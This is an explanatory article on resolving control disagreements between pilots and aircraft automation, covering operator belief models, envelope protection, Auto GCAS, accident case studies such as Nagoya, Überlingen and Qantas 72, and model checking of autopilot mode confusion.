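# Modelling human operators' beliefs to resolve disagreements between humans and automated systems

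## What a disagreement over control is, and why the operator's beliefs matter

Pilots share control of a modern aircraft with machines. An autopilot holds height and heading, a flight management computer follows a stored route, and protective functions intervene when the aircraft nears a stall. Drivers, air traffic controllers and chemical plant staff work with comparable equipment. In each case, the operator is the human who supervises or controls the system. The operator and the machine usually issue compatible commands, but in a disagreement over control they issue, or are about to issue, commands that conflict. Some engineers and psychologists propose resolving these disagreements by giving the machine a model of what the operator believes and is trying to do.

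A disagreement over control can end in a fatal crash, as it did at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994. *Cognitive Mismatches in the Cockpit*, by Baxter, Besnard and Riley, recounts the last 100 seconds of the flight. The first officer of the Airbus A300-600 mistakenly engaged go-around mode, which applies full thrust and climbs away from the runway. The captain noticed within five seconds and told him to disengage it. The first officer instead left it on and tried to push the nose down against it. The crew then switched on the autopilot, the movable tailplane took over the aircraft's pitch, and the nose rose again. The captain took the controls and twice expressed puzzlement, but could not stop the climb. The aircraft stalled with its nose 52 degrees up, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

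### Authority, modes and two kinds of model

Authority is the right to prevail when commands conflict. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, divide it into grades. An agent with access can use a resource, such as the pitch control. An agent with pre-emption can also take the resource from another agent at will, and one with a control guarantee can keep what it has taken. Authority is always relative to another agent, so when one agent gains it, the other loses it. If both can pre-empt, they can take control from each other indefinitely. At Nagoya, pushing firmly on the control column would normally have disconnected the autopilot, but that function did not work below 1,500 feet, so the crew's push carried less authority than it would have at a higher altitude.

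A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input. Operators lose track of modes, which often leads to an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its operator did not expect.

A mental model is what the human believes about how the machine works and what it will do next. An operator model is a representation, in the software or in its designers' analysis, of what the operator believes, intends and is likely to do. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) distinguishes the machine's actual goals and capabilities, the human's actual goals and capabilities, and the model each has of the other. Errors in the two models need different repairs. If a pilot misunderstands the autopilot, explanation or training can help. If the operator model is wrong about the pilot, explaining the autopilot to the pilot will not correct it. The literature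 uses these terms inconsistently. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses "mental model" for the machine's model of the human, while *OntoPret* (2025) uses it for an agent's representation of its own beliefs and goals.

A belief is whatever an agent takes to be true, whether or not it is true. An intention is the goal or plan the agent is acting on. Neither word implies that machines have an inner life. An autopilot's altitude estimate functions as a belief and its target altitude as an intention. A first-order belief is about the world, such as "there is a ridge ahead". A second-order belief is about what someone else believes, such as "the pilot thinks the way ahead is clear".

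### Logical, physical and knowledge conflicts

*What the heck is it doing?* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2012) defines a conflict as two actions that push the system towards different states when the difference matters for safety or the mission. It sorts conflicts into three classes and illustrates each with two agents controlling one aircraft.

In a logical conflict, the agents' goals contradict each other. For example, an aircraft is at 4,000 feet, and one agent is trying to reach 6,000 while the other is trying to reach 2,000. In a physical conflict, the goals are independent but draw on the same limited resource, as when one agent needs thrust for a climb, the other needs it for a turn, and the engines cannot supply both. In a knowledge conflict, the agents have the same goal but different information. For example, both are aiming for 5,000 feet, but one believes the aircraft is at 6,000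 and descends, while the other believes it is at 4,000 and climbs.

An observer who saw only the controls could not tell the logical conflict from the knowledge conflict, since in both of them one agent climbs and the other descends. Each kind of conflict needs a different remedy. Opposed goals call for a trade-off or a rule of precedence, and even a perfect account of the pilot's beliefs would not reconcile them. Scarce thrust calls for a way of sharing it. A knowledge conflict disappears once both agents have the right altitude, which requires finding out who believes what. An operator model can do this. It can also help identify the kind of conflict, because many apparent clashes of goals are actually differences of information.

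Pizziol and his co-authors describe a knowledge conflict that arose by chance in July 2011, during trials of an unmanned helicopter called Ressac. The helicopter was meant to fly to waypoint alpha and then to waypoint beta. When it began to rain, a safety pilot took manual control to land. On the way down he accidentally flew over alpha, and the software advanced to the next phase of the plan. The rain stopped, he handed control back, and the helicopter set off for beta. The operators, who expected it to resume the leg to alpha, took its behaviour for a failure and began to panic. About a dozen other team members were present, and none of them worked out what the machine was doing.

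One remedy is to tell the operators when the software changes phase. Pizziol and colleagues recommend this but caution that an operator may miss or misread the message, so sending it does not guarantee that the operator's beliefs will change.

### One descent, four situations

In a hypothetical case, an aircraft is descending towards high ground. The machine calculates from its terrain database and position estimate that the aircraft will hit the ground unless somebody levels off, and the machine would climb. The pilot makes no new input, and the descent continues. Four different situations fit these facts.

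- (a) The pilot is aware of the terrain and about to level off. The machine does best to leave the controls alone.
- (b) The pilot is unaware of the terrain. A warning may be enough, since a pilot who knew about the ridge would climb too.
- (c) The pilot is right, because the machine's terrain or position data are wrong and there is no ridge on this path. The machine should yield. A forced climb would solve no problem and could create one.
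- (d) The pilot is incapacitated. A warning reaches nobody, and what remains is a takeover, in which the machine acts against or in place of the operator's command.

All four pilots make the same control input, so a machine that uses only the input must treat them alike. Existing alarms already have this problem. Baxter and his co-authors point out that flying at low altitude with the landing gear up can set off several alarms at once. These can hinder recovery if the crew are low by mistake, and are an unnecessary distraction if they are low on purpose.

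A pilot can also be "unaware" of something other than the terrain. They may know about the ridge but believe that the autopilot will level off above it, when the autopilot is in a mode that won't. This pilot needs to know what the autopilot will do, and a terrain warning gives them only information they already have about the ground.

Designers are most likely to leave out the situation in which the pilot is right. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, divides conflicts differently, into differences of observation, of interpretation and of action, with each tending to lead to the next. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are among Wen's examples: a sensor fault triggered a flight-control function that pushed the nose down and kept the pilots from pulling it up. Wen writes the machine's reading as the true value plus any sensor fault or cyberattack, and the human's reading as the true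 value plus any human error or sabotage. Subtract one from the other and the true value cancels:

difference = (sensor fault + cyberattack) − (human error + sabotage)

A large gap therefore shows that somebody is wrong, but not who. If the designers of an operator model assume that the terrain data are correct, their machine will classify every pilot who rightly disagrees with the data as unaware. Moorman, Zhao, Luebbers and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, drop the assumption that either side starts with the correct picture. They propose that the human and robot talk through their differences using a language model, though a pilot close to the ground has little time for that.

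A machine that tracks the human's intention but neglects its own reliability can do worse than the human alone. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026) compared ways of dividing control between a person and a robot. People who steered the robot entirely by hand completed 83 per cent of tasks. When the robot took more authority as its confidence in the person's intention rose, success fell to 44 per cent, because the robot could identify the person's intention correctly and still carry it out badly. Adding an estimate of the robot's own competence raised success to 92 per cent. Robot tasks are very different from flight near terrain, but the fall from 83 to 44 per cent is large, and it can occur even when the robot reads the human correctly.

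Pilots can become incapacitated, yet Tessier and Dehais observe that designers often treat the operator as an infallible last resort, and so give the machine no model of the operator's capacities or state. They point to work that uses eye tracking and physiological measurements to diagnose an impaired operator. Operators can also be impaired without being incapacitated. In simulator experiments, a conflict with the automation absorbed nearly all of the operators' attention, so they neglected visual and auditory alarms. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling, and Tessier and Dehais cite a report by the French air accident investigators that held it responsible for more than 40 per cent of casualties in light-aircraft crashes. A pilot in this condition is conscious but unaware, and another alarm may not help. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* tested removing information instead,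 to free the operator's attention, in an experiment where a ground robot's failing battery put it in conflict with its operator.

### The false-belief test

Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, defines theory of mind as the capacity to ascribe mental states to others and to use those ascriptions for prediction and inference. The hard part is ascribing a belief one thinks is false. In the classic test of this ability, a child watches a story with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While Sally is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where she will look. The right answer is the basket, but a child who answers from their own knowledge will say the box. To answer correctly, the child must keep the marble's location separate from Sally's belief about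 it. Gurney adds that the test may also measure how much people's own knowledge affects their judgement of what a less informed person will think. Once experimenters removed that effect, three-year-olds did about as well as older children.

In the cockpit, the pilot is in Sally's position, and the marble corresponds to any fact that can change while the pilot's attention is elsewhere, such as the autopilot's mode. The automation is in Anne's position because it can change the mode by itself, as the Ressac software changed phase while the safety pilot was dealing with the rain. If it has an operator model, it is also in the child's position, because it has to predict what the pilot will do next. During a descent towards terrain, a machine that fails the test predicts the pilot's actions as if the pilot also knew its terrain data. It therefore classifies the continued descent as deliberate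 and waits for the pilot to level off, which the pilot will not do. A machine that passes can represent both the ridge ahead and the pilot's belief that there is no ridge.

The machine may have less reliable information than the child in this comparison. The child sees Sally leave the room and knows where the marble is, but the machine may have no record of whether the pilot looked at the terrain display, and its own belief about the ridge may be false. Gurney also argues that much social interaction doesn't need theory of mind, and that theory of mind is useful only when the two sides hold different information.

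### Before, after and during operation

Designers can use an operator model to find faults in a machine before it flies. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, modelled an autopilot's logic and tracked both the mode it was in and the mode a pilot would believe it was in, given the pilot's own actions and the feedback the pilot received. They assumed that the pilot understood the autopilot's logic and could err only by missing a mode change. Even this simple model identified three mode changes that could leave the pilot mistaken about the autopilot's mode, and ten light-aircraft pilots then flew all three in a simulator. In the first, air traffic control told them to level off beneath another aircraft, and the autopilot, close to its speed limit, switched itself to a climb. Nine pilots met the conflict and eight of them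 failed to resolve it, although all had practised recovering from it in training just beforehand. Airline pilots have more experience of automation and might have done better.

An investigator works backwards from what the crew did to what they may have believed. Rungta, Brat and colleagues (2013), in *Aviation Safety*, simulated the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. A controller told the crew of a Tupolev to descend just before their onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed them to climb. They obeyed the controller and collided with a Boeing whose crew were descending on the instructions of their own TCAS. In the simulation, every pilot and controller had beliefs that changed with what they saw and heard. Two of ten runs ended in a collision, and in both the controller spoke between the first TCAS alert and the instruction that followed it. In other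 runs, a difference of a few seconds kept the aircraft apart. Such a simulation shows that certain beliefs and timings are sufficient for the accident, but it cannot establish what the crew believed. Rungta and colleagues say they do not know what the Tupolev's pilots would have done if the controller had stayed silent.

The most ambitious use of the operator model is to consult it during operation and let it influence who controls. Dehais, Goudou and colleagues (2005), in *Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots*, proposed an onboard prediction assistant, prompted by evidence that conflicts disrupt a crew's thinking. Researchers in shared control call the moment-to-moment division of authority arbitration. Some adjust it according to the distance to obstacles or the force between person and robot. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*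 (2026) objects that such methods can make the controller work against the human's intentions, because they don't work out the person's goal from observed actions, a step called intent inference. *Toward Strategy Identification and Subtask Decomposition In Task Exploration* (2025) ranks anticipating a user's intentions, beliefs and actions as harder than anticipating the machine's own actions or the outcome of the teamwork. A designer can spend months on this inference and an investigator has recordings, but a system in operation may have only seconds. TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, issues its instruction about 35 seconds before a predicted collision.

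Errors in an operator model also do more harm here, because they affect how the automation moves the controls. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) limits the damage with a fallback that is always available, in which the automation disengages and the pilot has full authority. This protects a pilot who is right about the terrain but doesn't help one who is unconscious.

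## Fixed rules that settle control without modelling the pilot

For aircraft in service, engineers and regulators decide in advance who prevails when commands conflict, and they write the rule into the software or the crew's procedures. The aircraft do not estimate what their pilots believe, but each rule still depends on an assumption about pilots, such as that they know which mode the autopilot is in or that they would not deliberately fly into a mountain.

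### Hard and soft limits

Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. If the nose comes up too far, the wing stalls and loses lift, and if the pilot manoeuvres too hard, the structure may break. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can therefore block a command that would take the aircraft outside the envelope.

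In normal operation, the computers on Airbus fly-by-wire airliners such as the A320 and A330 enforce hard limits. They keep the nose between 15 degrees below the horizon and 30 degrees above it, and the load between −1 and 2.5 g, where 1 g is normal gravity. They also cap the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, because too large an angle causes a stall. Near that cap, they disconnect the autopilot and can apply full thrust regardless of where the pilot has set the thrust levers. A pilot who holds the stick fully back gets the hardest pull-up the limits allow.

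On the Boeing 777 the limits are soft. As the pilot nears one, motors increase the force needed to move the controls. The resistance warns the pilot, who can still exceed the limit by pulling hard enough.

The case for hard limits is that they let a frightened pilot act quickly. A pilot who sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick hard back at once and get close to the best climb available, without having to judge how near the aircraft is to a stall. With soft limits, the pilot must judge how much resistance to override, and may stall the aircraft or climb less than it could have. Hard limits suit any pilot who asks for more than the envelope allows by mistake, or who would be content with the most it allows.

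Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency. They often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in February 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, twice what an Airbus would allow, and landed the damaged aircraft. Damaging the airframe is reasonable when a pilot is about to hit the sea. But hard limits might have kept the 747 from rolling into the dive, which weakens the example. Soft limits also rely on the guess that a pilot who pushes through the resistance knows something the computers don't, when a panicking or disoriented pilot may push just as hard.

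Airbus designers also allowed for faults in the machine. When the flight computers detect that certain sensors or computers have failed, they switch to a "law" with fewer protections, regardless of the pilot's beliefs or condition. In direct law, the stick moves the control surfaces with no protections.

### Pushing against the autopilot

On many aircraft, another rule disconnects the autopilot when a pilot pushes firmly on the controls. On the Airbus A310, a push did not disconnect it in go-around mode, and the crew had to press a button instead. This prevented an accidental knock from disconnecting the autopilot close to the ground, but the crew had to know that the effect of a push depended on the mode.

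On 11 February 1991 an A310 of the East German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow on autopilot. At 1,550 feet the controller told the crew to go around because the runway was not clear. They pressed the go-around buttons, raised the landing gear and set a new target altitude, and the autopilot began a normal climb. Forty-one seconds later the captain felt that the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward, believing that this disengaged the autopilot.

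The captain's push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane, to bring the nose down. The autopilot stayed on, still flying the go-around, and countered by tilting the whole tailplane to bring the nose up. While the two inputs roughly cancelled, neither showed in the aircraft's path, so the captain kept pushing and the tailplane kept moving.

At the selected altitude, the continued force on the column did disconnect the autopilot. The crew did not notice because they thought they had already disconnected it. The disconnection ended the disagreement over control, but the tailplane stayed where the autopilot had left it and the engines were still at go-around thrust. The aircraft climbed almost vertically to 5,580 feet, stalled, and dived to 1,487 feet. It then climbed to 5,787 feet and stalled again, and on the next climb it reached 7,355 feet. It stalled four times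 in a little over six minutes. The crew regained control only after they reduced thrust and unintentionally changed the tailplane setting. All 109 people on board were unhurt.

German investigators found no technical fault. The captain had flown 5,669 of his 6,399 hours on the Ilyushin 18, an older turboprop, and only 730 on the A310. His push was good evidence that he wanted the nose down and thought he was in control. The autopilot countered it as it would a gust of wind. The crew at Nagoya encountered the same logic three years later.

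### Two accidents that call for opposite rules

A simple rule could settle every such conflict by always giving control to the human, or always to the machine. Two accidents show what is wrong with each option.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight control computers had a filter for such spikes, but two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart could get past it. The computers then commanded the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. Less than three minutes later, it pitched down again. The two dives injured 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

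The pilots were right. They had been in steady level flight, and the cockpit was producing contradictory stall and overspeed warnings. But the rule gave stall protection priority over the stick, which is appropriate only if the measured angle of attack is correct. Pulling back on the stick is the same input whether the stall is real or false. Soft limits would probably have helped the captain, although a manufacturer's general philosophy doesn't guarantee how a particular system will behave, as Boeing's 737 MAX showed.

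The 2002 collision over Überlingen, which killed 71 people, supports the opposite rule. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller instead of TCAS, and the aircraft would have passed safely if they had followed TCAS. Each crew's compliance with TCAS was effective only if the other crew also complied. The controller repeated his order to descend without knowing that TCAS had issued any instruction, because the system sent nothing to his screen.

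The crew's operations manual was contradictory. It described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, but it also forbade manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets the rules for international flight, afterwards stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise.

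That rule works only if both crews comply. TCAS cannot move the controls, and in 2002 it kept instructing the Boeing's crew to descend while the Tupolev was also descending. A later version checks whether each aircraft is following its instruction, and can reverse the instructions if one is not. It does not estimate why a crew has failed to comply, so the remedy is the same whether they misheard, trusted a controller or saw the other aircraft.

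No fixed order of precedence between human and machine would have been right both at Überlingen, where the machine had the better information, and over the Indian Ocean, where the pilots did.

### How Auto GCAS decides when to act

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, goes further than TCAS and takes the controls. The US Air Force introduced it on its F-16 fighters in the autumn of 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called out "altitude" and then "pull up", and his instructor shouted over the radio three times, but he could not respond. At about the time of the third shout, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level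 and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Although preventing collisions is the system's purpose, it ranked last, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

- **Do no harm.** The recovery must not injure the pilot or leave the aircraft uncontrollable. The pilot can interrupt it. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed.
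- **Do not interfere.** The system must not act during landings. The pilot can switch it off or choose a lower level of protection, and the system must tell the pilot when a recovery starts and ends.
- **Prevent collisions.** The system recovers the aircraft when its projected recovery path meets the terrain, and stops as soon as the aircraft will clear it.

The third group contains the trigger. Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now: a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. In simplified form,

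margin = the smallest value, along the recovery path, of (height of the path − height of the terrain − buffer)

The system acts when the margin for escape falls to zero. A pilot can therefore stay on a collision course with a hillside for many seconds without triggering it, as long as there is still room to pull out.

This delay also keeps the system out of the pilot's way. Engineers call an unwanted intervention a nuisance, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that interventions must be "timely and aggressive" to avoid being one. The designers of Auto GCAS defined the time available as zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery at the limit of their comfort. They then rated its timing, its aggressiveness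 and their own anxiety. From these results, the engineers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an aware pilot would already have acted.

The system therefore has a 1.5-second window in which to act. If it acts earlier, it interrupts pilots who know what they are doing, and if it acts later, the aircraft hits the ground. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft was descending at more than 900 feet a second, so it would lose roughly 1,350 feet in that time.

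Waiting for this window takes the place of estimating the pilot's beliefs. A pilot who knew the ground was close would have pulled up by then, so one who has not either does not know or cannot act on the knowledge. The engineers made this inference once, using data on how pilots behave. In flight, Auto GCAS only has to calculate a distance, and it needs no camera on the pilot's eyes.

The first step is not always true, and several of the other requirements deal with its exceptions. A pilot who is landing knows about the ground and descends towards it anyway, so the system must not act during landings. A pilot on a low-level mission may be comfortable with less than the usual clearance, so Auto GCAS has a "norm" setting and a "min" setting with smaller buffers and less protection. By choosing "min", the pilot gives the system information about their intentions that it cannot work out itself.

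The method also depends on a powerful manoeuvre. A gentler pull needs more room and must start sooner, when an attentive pilot may still be planning to level off. It would therefore be harder for an airliner limited to 2.5 g than for an F-16 to have a recovery that starts late enough to show that the pilot is unaware but early enough to save the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues mention experimental versions for cargo aircraft and small drones that consider three or more escape manoeuvres. A common approach with several manoeuvres is to wait until only one remains available. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has sponsored an evaluation of a version that NASA designed for light aircraft. The evaluation counts wrongly withholding a recovery as a nuisance, as well as wrongly making one.

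### The record

The most recent public figure for Auto GCAS is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave it on 2 December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which also reported that Israel will fit the system to its own F-16s. Hobbs and Li (2023) had already reported 13 pilots in 12 aircraft in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, so either the system has saved no F-16 since then or nobody has updated the total. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

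These totals leave out other types of aircraft. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 pilot who was concentrating on a display and let the aircraft roll to 135 degrees, almost upside down, while the nose dropped. Auto GCAS took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and finished the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. The pilot was conscious throughout, but the system made the same kind of recovery as it had for the unconscious student.

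Lockheed Martin and the laboratory helped to develop Auto GCAS, so neither is an impartial source. The individual incidents are still hard to dismiss, particularly the one in Arizona, for which the Air Force released the cockpit video. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths caused by flying a working aircraft into the ground, but a count of saves cannot confirm this. That would also require data on the crashes the system failed to prevent and the hours flown.

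There is no comparable public count of nuisance activations. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists the saves but not how often the system has pulled up a pilot who was already in control of the situation. The system is required to record every activation, so the Air Force presumably has the data. The omission matters because pilots can switch the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who thought that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers therefore accepted only a very low rate of false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where a false alarm delays a passenger by a few seconds but an undetected person could be crushed.

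For years, the US Navy's Super Hornet fighters have carried a system that warns the pilot instead of taking control. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) quotes a budget request in which the Navy said that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades. Briggs (2026) describes a test over the Californian desert in which a similar system took control of an older Hornet seconds before a simulated impact. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets and to the Growler, their electronic-warfare version.

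### What the rules can and cannot tell apart

Fixed rules are predictable. An F-16 pilot knows that Auto GCAS will make one manoeuvre, the same one the pilot was trained to make. Hobbs and colleagues credit this familiarity with much of the system's good reputation among pilots. Fixed rules are also easier to test. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes such collision-avoidance systems as supervisors that let the pilot fly without interruption until safety is at risk. The supervisor receives the aircraft's state and the pilot's command, and outputs either that command or a safer one. Its output does not depend on how the pilot chose the command, so engineers can verify the supervisor without a theory of the pilot and need not repeat the work for each new pilot. Hobbs and Li call the human in this arrangement a black box. The guarantee depends on the quality of the aircraft model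 and the data behind it, which engineers know how to check.

The descent towards high ground shows the drawback of these rules. The pilot may be aware of the ridge and about to level off, unaware of it, correct in believing there is no ridge, or incapacitated. Envelope protection helps in none of these cases, because an aircraft can fly into a ridge at a normal speed and attitude. A terrain warning sounds the same in all four, and only the unaware pilot gains much from it.

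Auto GCAS does better because it waits until the last moment to act, which separates an aware pilot from the others as long as the pilot levels off before then. It cannot distinguish an unaware pilot from an incapacitated one, but this does no harm during the recovery because both need the same climb. The difference matters afterwards because the system returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, which suits a pilot who was distracted but doesn't help one who is still unconscious. The student over Arizona regained consciousness during the recovery and added his own pull to the system's.

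Auto GCAS fails when the pilot is right about the terrain and the system's map is wrong. If the map shows a ridge that does not exist, a fully aware pilot has no reason to pull up, so inaction does not show that the pilot is unaware. The integrity checks exist partly to stop the system from rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling it into the ground. They can detect a broken navigation unit, but a working unit with a wrong map can pass them. The system then pulls up at 5 g to avoid the nonexistent ridge, unless the pilot interrupts the manoeuvre. An unconscious pilot cannot do this, so an override shows that the pilot is conscious. But a disoriented pilot can override the system as easily as one who is right, and the system gives up control in either case.

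## Comparing the pilot's mental model with the machine before it flies

The Interflug captain over Moscow pushed on the control column because he believed this would disconnect the autopilot, but in go-around mode it did not. Designers can search for such misunderstandings before an aircraft flies. They describe how the autopilot changes mode and how a pilot would expect it to, then have a computer look for a sequence of events after which the two descriptions give different modes. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, developed a way to do this in the late 1990s.

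### State machines and model checking

The pilot's mental model and the machine are each described as a finite state machine, which has a limited set of states, a set of events, and rules that give the next state for each state and event. A lamp with a push-button has two states, on and off, and one event, a press, which switches it from one state to the other. An autopilot's modes can also serve as states. The designer leaves out whatever does not affect the modes. To study how an aircraft levels off, for example, the designer needs only the events "the aircraft comes near the selected altitude" and "the aircraft reaches it", not its altitude in feet.

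Model checking is an exhaustive search of such a machine. The program starts from the initial state, applies every possible event, and records the resulting states. It does the same from each new state until no more appear. In each state it tests a condition the designer has said must always hold, and if the condition fails, it prints the events that led there. To compare an autopilot with a mental model, the designer runs the two machines side by side on the same events and has the program test that they agree.

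Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, compares model checking with simulator trials. A test pilot behaves more like an airline pilot than a state machine does, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. He reports that, in computer hardware and communication protocols, searching all of a simplified model generally finds more faults than testing part of the real system. He recommends model checking as a supplement to trials with people.

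His descriptions are deliberately loose, so they allow sequences that physics rules out, such as reaching the selected altitude before coming near it. If the search finds no disagreement even with these extra sequences included, a stricter description would have none either. If it does find one, the designer has to check whether the sequence could really happen.

### The MD-88 altitude capture

Rushby's main example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, the function that levels the aircraft off at the selected altitude. He set a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that holds the airspeed and lets the rate of climb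 vary. Three seconds later the autopilot began to level the aircraft off, and a tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and levelled off at about 5,500.

He was mistaken, because the capture had armed and his turn of the wheel had cancelled it. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, explain how by reducing the autopilot to four states:

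- **Holding:** the autopilot keeps the current altitude.
- **Unlimited:** the aircraft climbs with no altitude at which to stop.
- **Armed:** the aircraft climbs and will stop at the selected altitude.
- **Capturing:** the aircraft is close to the selected altitude and is levelling off.

A plausible mental model has only three states because it merges "armed" and "capturing" into a single state, in which the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. A pilot may know that the autopilot flies the last part of the climb differently but consider this a detail. Mental models are useful because they leave out details, so a missing state is a problem only if it makes the pilot's predictions wrong.

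While the altitude capture is armed, setting a new rate of climb changes how fast the aircraft climbs and leaves the capture armed. But the autopilot disarms the capture when it starts to level off. If the pilot sets a new rate of climb then, the aircraft stops levelling off and nothing is left to stop the climb.

| Event | Real autopilot | Pilot's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the climb | Unlimited | Will not stop |
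| Pilot arms the capture | Armed | Will stop at the selected altitude |
| Aircraft comes near the selected altitude | Capturing | Will stop at the selected altitude |
| Pilot selects a new rate of climb | Unlimited | Will stop at the selected altitude |

Rushby gave both descriptions to a search program called Murφ, reducing the mental model to whether the pilot expects a capture. The condition was:

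pilot expects capture = (autopilot is armed) or (autopilot is capturing)

Murφ found the sequence in the table in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer. This flaw was already known, so finding it again was only weak evidence for the method. The attempts to repair the flaw are better evidence.

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had found the same flaw by examining a specification by hand. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude and holds it. The pilot can then set a new rate of climb without removing the altitude limit, which eliminates the divergence in the table. When Rushby made this change and repeated the search, Murφ found another disagreement. Pressing the altitude-hold button now cancelled the capture, but the modelled pilot expected the capture to resume with the climb. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, although they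 had warned that their repair might upset other functions.

Rushby changed the button so that it only suspended the capture. The next search showed that a pilot who pressed the capture button again to cancel the capture would succeed before levelling-off began but fail once it had begun. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during levelling-off, and a final search of all seven reachable states found no disagreement.

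That result depends on the generous assumption that the pilot knows the button does nothing during the levelling-off. In Rushby's specification, a press at that moment leaves the pilot's expectation unchanged too, but a real pilot could easily think it had cancelled the capture. Rushby also says he does not know whether his specification matches the real autopilot, so a repaired MD-88 could still surprise its pilots even if the search finds no mismatch.

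Rushby used the same model to study a pilot with a bad memory. He added an event that could reverse the pilot's belief about whether the aircraft would level off at any time, and Murφ then found many disagreements. He next added a light that shows when the capture is armed, and had the modelled pilot check it before every action. With the light, the modelled pilot always knew what state the autopilot was in after an action. This supports adding the light if pilots look at it, but the captain in the NASA simulator moved the wheel only a tenth of a second after the display changed.

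### Where the mental model comes from

Researchers can try to discover an individual pilot's mental model with questionnaires and experiments, but this is slow and expensive, and the result applies only to that pilot. Rushby and his co-authors instead use a generic model. They take it from the training manual, which is written partly to give pilots such a model, or from a simple requirement, such as that pressing a button should alternately turn a function on and off.

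With experience, pilots simplify the mental model they learned from the manual. Denis Javaux describes how they forget rules they rarely need and merge similar rules into one. Drawing on his work, Rushby (2001) proposes in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors* that designers check the autopilot against the manual's model, simplify the model in these two ways, and check again, changing the design whenever either check fails.

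*Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) describes a rarely used autopilot rule that surprised several Airbus A320 crews. If the aircraft went too fast while descending at a selected rate, the autopilot switched to a mode that flew towards the selected altitude. That altitude is normally below a descending aircraft, but on a late, steep approach Airbus recommended selecting the altitude for a possible go-around, which could be above the aircraft. If the crew then extended the flaps too early, the speed limit fell, the autopilot switched modes, and the aircraft began to climb. Airbus offered airlines a redesign that keeps the aircraft descending, but less steeply. Murφ found the problem in the old design and none in the new one, although the researchers knew the answer in advance.

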